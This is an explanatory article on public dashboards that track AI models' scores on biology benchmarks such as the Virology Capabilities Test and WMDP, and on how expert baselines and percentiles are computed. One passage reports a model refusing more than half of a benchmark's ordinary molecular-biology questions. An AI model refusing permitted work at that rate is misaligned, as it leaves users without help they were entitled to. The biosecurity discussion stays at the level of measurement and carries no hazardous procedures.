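# Public dashboards of AI biology benchmarks: how capability indices are built and how models compare with human experts

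## What a biology benchmark dashboard shows

A biology benchmark dashboard is a public web page that collects the scores of AI models from many companies on tests of biology knowledge and laboratory skill, and plots them over time. AI companies also publish test results when they release a model, but each company chooses its own tests, and some publish no results. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the releases of eight companies and found nothing from four of them about whether they had tested for biological risk. From company releases, a reader can rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's test, except on a few public question sets. The people who run a dashboard address this by giving every model the same questions.

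The main example is "Trends in Biology", which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, put online in June 2026. It shows AI models in order of release date, with a line for each benchmark that follows the leading models' scores and a mark for the human experts' score. It also shows one combined score, the Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio computes with a method that the research group Epoch AI uses for general AI ability. The charts cover more than three years and nine companies. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025), a grant record, lists $18,550 for the project, a site that would allow "more rigorous public conversations" about what AI can do in biological research. SecureBio wrote many of the tests itself. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it also licenses tests to several leading AI companies, so some of the companies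 whose models it scores are its customers.

### How to read the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers put to many models. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, and what counts as right depends on the rule. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), for example, has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods and on experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out the correct ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team at Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), writes the scoring rule as:

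$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model picked. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so one wrong selection means no credit for the question.

This rule makes scores look lower than most readers would expect. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly nine times in ten, with random mistakes. On a question with six statements, the chance of a perfect match is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. With ten statements, it drops to about 35%. A score of 50% can therefore reflect a good command of the material. Guessing rarely works. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would match the key once in 16 tries on the shortest questions and once in 1,024 on the longest.

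The MBCT is a static test, in which the model answers each question directly, without tools. Static tests can also ask for free text. SecureBio's World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points it must and must not contain. In agentic benchmarks, the model carries out a task with tools such as code, search or simulators, and the grader scores what it produces. One task in ABC-Bench, SecureBio's agentic suite, requires the model to write a working program for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai (2025) called the static format "pretty limited" because it covers a single question and a single reply, whereas a biologist with a failed experiment would go back and forth with the model.

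Testers also have to choose a harness, the software, tools and settings with which they run a model. This choice can change a score for reasons unrelated to biology. Reflection's team ran the MBCT in a common testing program whose instructions set a fixed answer format, with a dollar sign in front of a placeholder for the letters. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the program then treated clear answers as missing. This would have understated those models' ability in molecular biology if the team had not removed the sign before scoring. To address the general problem, SecureBio runs every model through one standard pipeline with identical configurations.

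Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, have the highest scores on the chart. The chart compares them with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same benchmark under stated conditions. For the MBCT, SecureBio sets the reference at 33%, which is above the median expert biologist's score. Each expert answered only a subset of questions that matched their expertise. Reflection's model, Beam, scored 48.5% and ranked eighth among thirteen open-weight models. All thirteen beat the 33% reference, and the best scored about 59%.

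Some charts show the expert percentile instead of accuracy. This is the share of tested experts whom a model outscores, with the model and each expert compared on the questions that expert answered. The same result can look very different on the two measures. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test, its best-known benchmark, which covers practical virology lab work. The model's accuracy was 52.0%, but it was at the 100th percentile because it outscored every specialist who had taken the test.

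A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Before it reaches that point, a benchmark can keep ranking models long after they have outscored every human expert. But it may saturate sooner than the distance to 100% suggests, because human experts also wrote the answer key. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written in July 2026 as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe pointed out that once models outperform the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers. He also said scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another on supposedly uncontroversial topics. If that is true of the people who write benchmark questions, some of the points that models still miss may be due to errors in the key.

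Refusals complicate everything above. A model may decline to answer, usually because its developer trained it to avoid dangerous subjects, and a tester must decide whether to count that as a wrong answer. A refusal-corrected score measures accuracy only on the questions the model answered. On the MBCT, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest. Reflection scores the same benchmark but counts anything short of an exact match, including a refusal, as an error. Claude Opus 4 could not have reached 50% under that rule, even if all its answers were correct. The refusal-corrected score is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge (if the questions it skipped were no harder than the others), while the raw score is closer to what a user would get.

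### Why biology has charts of its own

Biology is the standard example of dual-use science, research that can serve medicine or cause deliberate harm. A researcher developing a vaccine needs ordinary skills such as growing cells, assembling DNA and working out why an experiment failed, and someone who intended harm would need them too. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems with such knowledge could speed up work such as drug discovery and better diagnosis, but could also lower the level of expertise that a weapons programme needs. A rising score on a biology benchmark is evidence of both possibilities and cannot separate them, so the same dashboard can interest drug developers and security officials.

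For the dashboard's safeguards line, SecureBio reports results on BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts divided into requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. A high score means the model can tell the two apart, but it isn't evidence of biological skill. The index and the lines for knowledge and agentic work measure ability.

Biology is also unusual in how much of it people learn at the bench and seldom write down. This tacit knowledge includes which step in a procedure tends to fail, what a healthy cell culture looks like, and when to distrust a result. It long seemed a natural barrier for AI models, since a model that learns from text should not pick up what nobody wrote. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test largely to probe that barrier, with questions whose answers are hard to find on the internet. But Ho and Berg single out one kind, *somatic* tacit knowledge, that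 multiple-choice questions generally do not test. It is the physical skill that comes from doing an experiment many times. A model may correctly explain why a sample became contaminated, but the person who follows its advice may still lack the skill to keep the next one clean.

How much this matters is disputed. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated the role of physical skill, because virologists who discuss the risks do not rank it far above other obstacles. Donoughe went further, writing that in SecureBio's experience scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If so, less of that knowledge is tacit than many believe. He gave no figures, and his group builds tests that rely on putting expertise into words, so his claim is best treated as an informed judgement on a question SecureBio is still studying.

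Cai observed that biology scores seem to follow the trends in other fields. A general index may well predict much of what a biology dashboard would show, but developers can deliberately make biology scores depart from those trends. Mueller and Donoughe describe how SecureBio gave leading AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics so that the companies could filter such material out of their training text. If the filtering works, a model could improve at mathematics and programming but not at the riskier parts of virology, and a chart of general ability would not reveal this.

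### Four claims behind one rising line

A dashboard directly measures whether a model scores higher than earlier models did. It also compares models with experts, but only with the experts who took the test and under the conditions in which they took it. It does not measure whether a model helps a person do laboratory work or raises the risk of harm, though people who discuss these charts often conflate all four claims. SecureBio's launch announcement leads with two results that a dashboard can measure: frontier models have passed the human expert baselines, and their capabilities continue to rise.

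A newer model may score higher than an older one because it refuses less or because the questions leaked into its training data (data contamination), so a higher score does not necessarily mean greater capability. SecureBio guards against leaks by keeping several benchmarks private, including the MBCT and WCB, but this prevents outsiders from judging the questions for themselves. Ho and Berg valued public benchmarks because anyone can look at the examples and form a view of what a score means.

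The claim that a model is "better than experts" is hard to interpret because it can mean better than the median expert or better than every expert, and the group may be small or uneven. On WCB, SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile and noted one exception, an expert who had answered only two questions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, which covers the ABC-Bench results, reports that scores varied widely between biologists, probably because they differed in motivation and programming skill. Every task in that suite required writing Python code. A model that beats a biologist there has shown that it can do the whole task, but part of its lead may come from programming.

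Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the refusal test, therefore separates real-world uplift studies from benchmarks, including benchmarks with applied, research-like tasks. Reflection's team likewise says that MBCT scores do not establish that a model can complete a laboratory workflow or that it improves a user's experimental performance.

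Comparing a model with experts can understate or overstate how much it would help a beginner. A model well below expert level might greatly help a beginner who knows even less, while one above every expert might be of little use to someone who cannot describe the problem, cannot spot a wrong answer or lacks the manual skill. Donoughe made a related point when he argued that the scientist and the AI increasingly work as a pair, so measuring the model alone can mislead. Cai reported that the SecureBio team had validated some model-written protocols in a real laboratory, which is good evidence that the instructions can work but does not show how a novice would fare with them.

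Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and can obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests addressed access to infrastructure only marginally, if at all, though they acknowledged that quite a lot of people already have such access. Two models with the same score can also pose quite different risks because their safeguards differ. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off, so the scores describe the model without a protection that OpenAI could apply when the public uses it. Users of an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards themselves.

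Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, provided the testers drew out its full ability, while a model that does well could be dangerous or could be limited by what the questions leave out. Mueller and Donoughe, who have reason to want their scores to matter, wrote in February 2026 that it "remains an open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. Companies have had to choose safeguards without an answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards because its testing could not rule out that the model crossed the company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model did. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests.

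## The first shared question sets and simple ways to compare scores, 2024 to spring 2025

Ho and Berg reviewed AI companies' tests for biological risk in June 2025 and found that the companies relied most often on three public question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test was new that year. The other two, WMDP and LAB-Bench, dated from 2024, and Ho and Berg already considered both largely saturated. They guessed that companies kept using them partly because reusing a test is easier than writing one, and partly because a public test lets people compare models from different companies.

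### The biology part of WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The two lead authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety, and several SecureBio researchers took part. The paper lists 1,520 biology questions, each with four options, but the version in Ho and Berg's chart has 1,273, so two published scores for "WMDP biology" may not cover exactly the same questions.

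To avoid publishing dangerous information, the team asked about knowledge that leads up to it, lies close to it or forms a small part of it, which is why the name includes "proxy". At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more judged whether each biology question was too sensitive to release. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them to test the proxy idea. The two open-weight models it tried, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the public and withheld sets, as they should if the public questions are a fair stand-in. This is some evidence that the public questions measure what the team wanted, although two models are a small sample.

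On WMDP's public biology questions, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5%, Yi-34B 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4 81.6%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the human expert baseline on WMDP as 60%. If that figure applies to the biology questions, even Zephyr-7B, a small model, outscored the experts when the benchmark came out.

Li and colleagues built WMDP largely for research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. Their own method lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that random guessing would give. A test for unlearning needs questions that models can already answer, so WMDP scores were high from the start. This makes the test poor for tracking progress, because a model that starts at 82% can gain at most 18 points, and fewer if the answer key contains mistakes. Ho and Berg also thought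 many of the questions resembled a science quiz more than laboratory work.

### LAB-Bench and its successor

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) in 2024 to test whether models could do everyday biological research. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original and introduces a harder replacement. LAB-Bench had eight groups of questions. Four dealt with the scientific literature: finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure, reading a table and searching supplementary files. The others covered biological databases, DNA and protein sequences, faulty laboratory protocols, and cloning, the assembly and copying of pieces of DNA.

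All of the questions were multiple choice, which made grading easy. FutureHouse also adapted them to the limits of 2024 models. It pasted DNA sequences into the question, whereas a biologist would open a file, and it supplied figures on their own, whereas a biologist would have to find them in a paper.

Several groups of questions were very hard for models at first, including ProtocolQA, for which experts put a mistake into a published protocol and asked what had gone wrong. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against an average of 79% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers. Models later passed the human score on the cloning questions, though Laurent and colleagues repeat the original paper's warning that the human results on those questions should be treated with caution.

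LAB-Bench's database questions are still difficult. They require a model to search specialised databases for particular records, and few models had search tools when LAB-Bench came out. Ho and Berg's phrase "largely saturated" therefore fits some parts of LAB-Bench better than others. They were writing about the question groups that companies used as risk tests, such as protocols, sequences, cloning and figures, and did not list the database questions.

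LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer. Laurent and colleagues compared models on matching groups of tasks from LAB-Bench and LABBench2. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the group. Much of that gap could reflect harder questions. The figure tasks give a cleaner comparison because the team set them in three ways, supplying the image, the whole paper, or nothing, in which case the model had to find the paper itself. Scores fell at each step. Models had become good at reading a figure they were given, which is what LAB-Bench tested, but were much less reliable at finding the right one.

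Companies still use the older sets. xAI's August 2026 model card for Grok 4.6 has separate sections for WMDP and LAB-Bench. That same month, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains came mainly from the remaining difficult tasks.

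### Old and new models on the same tests

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Lennart Justen, a co-author of WMDP, tested models from several companies and years on the same set of biology benchmarks. He ran the tests repeatedly and compared the results with expert scores. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a high score from a single run could be mistaken for progress.

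Ho and Berg took much of the data for their chart from Justen, using his results, sometimes alongside other sources, for seven question sets. Three were parts of LAB-Bench and one was WMDP's biology section. The others were PubMedQA, which asks about published medical research, and the biology questions from two general tests, MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA. Across the benchmarks in the chart, models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023. By mid-2025 the best models scored clearly above them, and on most of the tests they were approaching a perfect score.

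Different teams wrote these sets for different purposes, so one badly made test can't explain the pattern, but a weakness of the multiple-choice format could, because most of the questions use it. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and the average expert scored 38%.

### Three simple ways to compare scores

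**Raw accuracy** works well for comparing two models that take the same test under the same conditions, if the test has enough questions. At a score of 80%, chance variation is about 2 points either way on WMDP's biology section, but about 8 points either way on a 100-question test.

Raw accuracy is misleading when comparing scores across tests. A score of 30% is barely better than guessing on a four-option test, but it reflects real knowledge on a test with written answers. Raw accuracy also understates progress when scores are already high. Suppose every current model can answer 80 of a test's 100 questions, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 25% to 75%. That is a large improvement on the only questions that still separate models, but the total score rises only from 85% to 95%.

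**Accuracy corrected for guessing** removes the points that luck would supply. The usual formula assumes that the test-taker knows a share $c$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance $g$ of being right each time. The observed accuracy $p$ is then:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

On a four-option test, $g$ is 0.25, and a score of 70% becomes $(0.70-0.25)/(1-0.25)$, or 60%. This corresponds to a model that could answer 60 of 100 questions and got another 10 right by guessing on the remaining 40. The correction lowers Zephyr-7B's score after unlearning in Li and colleagues' study from 29.3% to about 6%, so by this measure the model retained almost none of the tested knowledge.

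The formula's weakness is that it assumes a model can either identify the correct answer or only guess at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, will average 50%. The formula turns this into a corrected score of one third, even though the model couldn't identify any of the answers outright. Clues in the wording cause a similar error, because a model that uses them is not guessing at random.

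The correction also doesn't account for how hard the questions are. LABBench2 shows how much this can matter. On a test with four options per question, guessing adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that knows nothing. For a model that scores 70%, it adds 10. The smallest drop Laurent and colleagues measured between the old questions and LABBench2 was 26 points, so the loss of lucky guesses can't explain it unless the old questions had fewer than four options. Most of the drop must come from the tasks themselves.

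**The ratio to an expert score** is meant to adjust for difficulty by dividing the model's accuracy by that of human specialists on the same test. The 78% on ProtocolQA and the 34% on BioLP-bench become ratios of 0.99 and 0.89, so both models were close to the average expert. This is probably the easiest of the three measures to explain to someone outside the field.

The ratio is only as reliable as the expert score, and its maximum differs between tests. A model that answered every question correctly would have a ratio of 1.27 on ProtocolQA and 2.63 on BioLP-bench, about twice as high. Guessing also distorts the ratio. GPT-4's 81.6% on WMDP biology is 1.36 times an expert score of 60%, but correcting both scores for guessing raises the ratio to 1.62.

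### Why none of them links an old test to a new one

All three measures fail when a test saturates and a harder one replaces it. In a hypothetical example, model A dates from 2023 and took only the old test, which had four options per question. Models B and C came later and took both that test and a new one with written answers. Experts score 60% on the old test and 30% on the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Average raw accuracy | Average corrected for guessing | Average ratio to experts |
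|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 70% | not taken | 70% | 60% | 1.17 |
| B (2024) | 90% | 20% | 55% | 53% | 1.08 |
| C (2026) | 92% | 60% | 76% | 75% | 1.77 |

B beat A by 20 points on the only test they both took, but B ranks below A on all three averages because B's includes a hard test that A did not take. Leaving out the new test corrects the order but puts B and C only 2 points apart, although they are 40 points apart on the new test. If the old test is left out instead, A has no score at all. The guessing correction and the expert ratio do not help, because each rescales one test at a time and neither contains information about how A would have done on the new test.

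The obvious remedy is to give A the new test. Justen's approach does this for older models, and it works as long as companies still offer them. It becomes less useful as tests get harder, because scores near zero separate models no better than scores near 100%. Some newer tests also require things that older models could not do. Many LABBench2 tasks involve opening files or searching the web, so a model from 2023 might score low only because it lacked the tools.

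Model B provides the useful evidence in the table because it took both tests while the old one still had room for higher scores. B's two scores give an idea of how much harder the new test is, and so of how far C has moved beyond A. Putting a number on that gap requires an assumption about how quickly scores rise with ability on each test. Epoch AI's general index and SecureBio's biology index add this by fitting all the models and tests to a common scale.

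## The Virology Capabilities Test and how an expert baseline is made, 2025

A common scale can rank models that never took the same test, but comparing them with human specialists requires recruiting specialists to answer the questions. The best-known result from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. That figure depends on who the virologists were and which questions they got, as well as on o3.

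Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, in a paper with Jasper Götting as first author. Chow reported these affiliations in the *Time* article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

### How virologists wrote the questions

The VCT has 322 questions on practical problems in virology. Each one describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Donoughe, a co-author, told Chow that in a typical question, someone growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell describes part of what has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The answer may depend on reading an image or tacit knowledge. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. The team left out general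 molecular biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an account by a virologist on the team, recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. The team met many of them at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology and reached others by email. 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. The team removed questions that people without virology expertise could answer with the help of web search.

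More than a third of the submitted questions were left out of the final test. Of the 322 that remain, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. AI Frontiers puts the number of virologists at 57 rather than 68. The lower figure might count only the people whose questions were kept, but that is a guess.

Ho and Berg thought the VCT was much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, largely because its questions start from problems that working virologists ran into. They doubted that the errors planted in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions resemble the ones people really make, and noted that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

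### What the answer format does to the scores

Test-takers can answer VCT questions in free text or from a list of statements. In the list format, which SecureBio recommends, they have to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones, as on the MBCT. In the version that Reflection ran for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each list had four to ten statements.

The arithmetic that turned 90% accuracy per statement into a score of 53% on six-statement questions also works in reverse. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability $a$, and the mistakes are independent of one another, the score $P$ on questions with $k$ statements gives an estimate of $a$:

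$$P = a^{k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = P^{1/k}$$

The experts averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%. If each question has six statements, those scores correspond to judging 78% and 87% of individual statements correctly. The figures are 69% and 81% with four statements, and 86% and 92% with ten. An expert who fails nearly four in five questions may therefore still judge most of the statements correctly. o3's score on whole questions is about twice the experts', but with six statements per question, its lead on individual statements is about nine percentage points.

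Real mistakes are not independent, because someone who misreads the scenario will probably get several statements wrong together. If so, the true share of correct statements is lower than these figures. But the calculation still shows why a score of 22.1% doesn't mean that virologists know only a fifth of virology.

### Who took the test, and under what conditions

SecureBio gave each virologist only a subset of the questions, matched to the areas of expertise they had declared, because it wanted to know how they would do on the methods they considered among their strongest. According to AI Frontiers, experts received no questions that they had helped to write or review. This precaution implies that some test-takers had also worked on the test, and so knew what kind of question to expect.

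Matching questions to each expert's speciality favours the humans, because a virologist would presumably score lower on the full test than on the part closest to their own work, while o3 had to answer everything. One weakness is that the experts described their own competence, so anyone who claimed too broad a range would have received questions outside their real speciality and scored lower.

"Expert" also covers a wide range of people. Chow referred to PhD-level virologists, but recruits needed only a year of graduate-level research, which a doctoral student can have. They averaged just under six years, so the group probably resembled the people who do the daily work in a virology laboratory more than the people who run one. That may be the right comparison for a test of troubleshooting, but it is a poor basis for saying that a model beats the leaders of the field.

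The experts had internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post that summarises the paper. Their scores therefore can't be explained simply by a lack of reference material. Internet access probably helped them less than it would in ordinary work, because the team had removed the questions that a web search could answer.

Participants with internet access could also have used AI models, which would have spoiled the baseline. SecureBio later asked some participants whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. Almost all also expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems. Such contamination was therefore probably minor in 2025, but anyone repeating the exercise today would have to guard against it much more carefully.

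Time and pay are harder to assess because SecureBio mentions neither in its account, and both can change a score. A person paid a flat fee per question earns more per hour by answering quickly, and under exact-match scoring one hasty mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A bonus for correct answers would encourage more care. Without knowing the time and pay, a reader can't tell how much effort the virologists' 22.1% score reflects.

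### The 2025 results

On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, which SecureBio put at the 94th percentile of the experts. It put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6%, at the 81st percentile, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, at the 75th. AI Frontiers adds o1 at the 89th, Gemini 1.5 Pro at the 67th and GPT-4o at the 53rd, and puts o3 at the 95th instead of the 94th. That difference does not matter, because in any group of fewer than 100 experts, a single person moves the percentile by more than a point.

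The models had improved quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions, and Chow reported that a preview of GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by almost 10 points. Chow also wrote that virtually every model outperformed the virologists, which is true of the average virologist. GPT-4o, at the 53rd percentile, did no better than nearly half of them, which is why Cai said only that it matched the median expert.

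The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out. SecureBio had not expected this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived only in the autumn of 2024, so they do not explain how the models' lead began. The forum post on the paper cites the delay in finding this as a reason to test models more thoroughly before release. If a benchmark takes a year or more to build, its makers will discover some capabilities late unless they can then run it on each new model as it appears.

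Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, well above the experts' average of 22.1%. Yet a quarter of the experts did at least as well as Claude on the questions both answered, so expert scores must have varied a lot. Some of that variation reflects real differences in skill, and some is luck, because each expert answered only part of the test.

### How the expert percentile works

With $J$ experts, the expert percentile is:

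$$\text{Percentile} = \frac{100}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\left[m_j > h_j\right]$$

$h_j$ is the score of expert $j$, and $m_j$ is the model's score on the same questions. The indicator equals 1 if the model did better and 0 if it did worse or tied. Here is a made-up example with five experts.

| Expert | Questions answered | Expert correct | Model correct on the same questions | Model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
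| A | 20 | 5 (25%) | 9 (45%) | yes |
| B | 10 | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) | no |
| C | 25 | 3 (12%) | 8 (32%) | yes |
| D | 15 | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | yes |
| E | 10 | 1 (10%) | 4 (40%) | yes |

The model outscores four of the five experts, so it is at the 80th percentile. Its overall accuracy on these 80 answers is 40%. If we had compared each expert with that average, D would have counted as better than the model, but only because D had easier questions, on which the model also did well. Comparing the model with each expert on the same questions corrects for this, which is the main reason to prefer the percentile to a comparison of averages when experts answer different subsets.

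The drawback is that the percentile doesn't reflect the size of each win. The model beat D by one question and C by five, but both wins count the same. One more correct answer from D would have tied the two and lowered the model to the 60th percentile. Two more correct answers from the model on B's questions would have raised it to the 100th. With more experts, each comparison moves the percentile less, but one or two questions can still decide a single comparison.

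### What ten questions can show about one expert

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score will typically land from a person's true ability by chance. For someone with true accuracy $p$ who answers $n$ questions, it is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an expert whose true accuracy is the group average of 22.1% answers ten questions, the standard error of their score is $\sqrt{0.221 \times 0.779 / 10}$, or about 13 percentage points. They would get every question wrong about 8% of the time and score 40% or more about 16% of the time. On 100 questions, the standard error would fall to about 4 points. For o3 on all 322 questions, it is a little under 3.

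If the same expert and a model with a true accuracy of 43.8% both answer those ten questions, and their successes are independent, the expert scores higher about 10% of the time and ties about another 11%. So if everyone answered ten questions, a model whose true accuracy was twice that of every expert in the group would land near the 79th percentile, not the 100th. With subsets that short, the 6% of virologists whom o3 failed to beat may have scored well by chance and need not be better than o3.

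Short subsets thus tend to pull a strong model's percentile down towards the middle. They can also produce human scores that no model can beat, because someone who answers two questions and gets both right scores 100%.

The group's average is much more reliable than any one member's score. If 30 experts with independent results answered ten questions each, chance would move their average by at least 2.4 points, and by more if they differed widely in skill. Bad luck on a few questions can make the 94th percentile figure less precise, but it can't plausibly explain the gap of nearly 22 points between 22.1% and 43.8%.

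### The best expert and a team of experts

SecureBio reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored at the 100th percentile, meaning that it beat everyone who took the test. Some virologists outside that group might still beat it. If the group is a random sample of $J$ virologists and none of them beats the model, as many as $1 - 0.05^{1/J}$ of all virologists could still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a group of 30, that is just under 10%. However, volunteers from a conference and an email campaign are not a random sample, and the most experienced people in a field may be the least likely to have time for a long test.

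A team is a harder opponent than any single expert. Suppose three average experts answer a six-statement question together and settle each statement by majority vote. If each of them is right on 77.76% of statements (the 78% from above, before rounding), and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3a^2 - 2a^3 = 3(0.7776)^2 - 2(0.7776)^3 \approx 0.8736$$

and the team gets the whole question right about 44% of the time. That is o3's score. The exact agreement is a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 34% for four statements and 58% for ten, and colleagues who trained in the same field will share some misconceptions. But it suggests that part of o3's lead over individual virologists is a lead that three virologists in a room could remove.

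Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, a grant record from March 2025, lists $37,000 for SecureBio to study how a group of experts performs on the VCT, on the grounds that a group working together puts a model's score in better context than virologists working alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 could already match a group of top-performing virologists, a finding from the institute's work with SecureBio.

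The institute had asked experts beforehand to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. The experts and a group of proven forecasters had expected models not to reach capabilities of this sort until 2030. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show that people in the field considered matching the top team much harder than matching the average virologist. As evidence that o3 has unusual practical knowledge, I would give the team result more weight than the 94th percentile.

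### Does the baseline understate the experts?

The answer key is one of several features of the test that could have made the virologists look worse than they are. SecureBio describes each scenario's answer as the consensus of a few virologists, and other specialists may reasonably disagree with it. Under the exact-match rule, an expert who disagrees with the key on one statement loses all credit for the question. If an expert has sound reasons to dispute just 3% of statements, 17% of six-statement questions will contain at least one that they dispute.

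SecureBio replies by pointing to the double-blind review and by offering a different reading of the result. In its view, individual experts were worse than expected at identifying what experts as a group would agree on, while models were surprisingly good at it. It thinks the field's consensus is scattered through the models' training text, so a model's answer works a little like a poll of many specialists. The calculation with three voters fits this reading. If this reading is right, o3's advantage came from breadth, and o3 need not have understood any one method better than someone who uses that method every week.

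Errors in the answer key would also have to hurt experts more than models to explain the gap. An error that affects both equally lowers both scores without changing their order. To close a gap of nearly 22 points, the key would have to reject good answers from experts while accepting the models' answers on the equivalent of about 70 of the 322 questions. That seems unlikely after expert review, although SecureBio acknowledges a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key.

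Motivation is a more serious worry, because the size of its effect is unknown and SecureBio's account offers little evidence about it. Under the six-statement assumption, the average expert would have to make about 40% fewer mistakes per statement to match o3's score. More time and a reason to double-check might achieve much of that reduction. However, the virologists had volunteered for the project, and o3 beat nearly all of them, so low effort would have to be widespread, rather than limited to a few people, to explain the result.

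Filtering the questions can also widen a model's measured lead over experts without any change in either's ability. The team removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and experts with internet access would presumably have found many of those easy as well. Suppose 40 of 100 draft questions are removed this way. Experts score 60% on these and 20% on the rest, while a model scores 70% and 45%. Before filtering, the experts score 36% overall and the model 55%. Afterwards, they score 20% and 45%. The model's lead grows from 19 points to 25, and its score goes from about one and a half times the experts' to more than twice.

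The lead would shrink with other invented numbers, since a model that learned from the web may also do best on material that is easy to find there. But the example does show that the 22.1% depends partly on how the team chose the questions. SecureBio defends the choice on the grounds that the test is meant to cover the problems on which virologists think a person is most likely to fail without experienced guidance. That is a good reason to ask hard questions, but it also means that the baseline describes experts at the edge of their competence and is a poor guide to how often they are right in a normal week.

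The images in two-thirds of the questions don't seem to be the reason for the experts' low score. On the text-only part of a revised version from 2026, the experts scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### Checking the baseline against reporting standards

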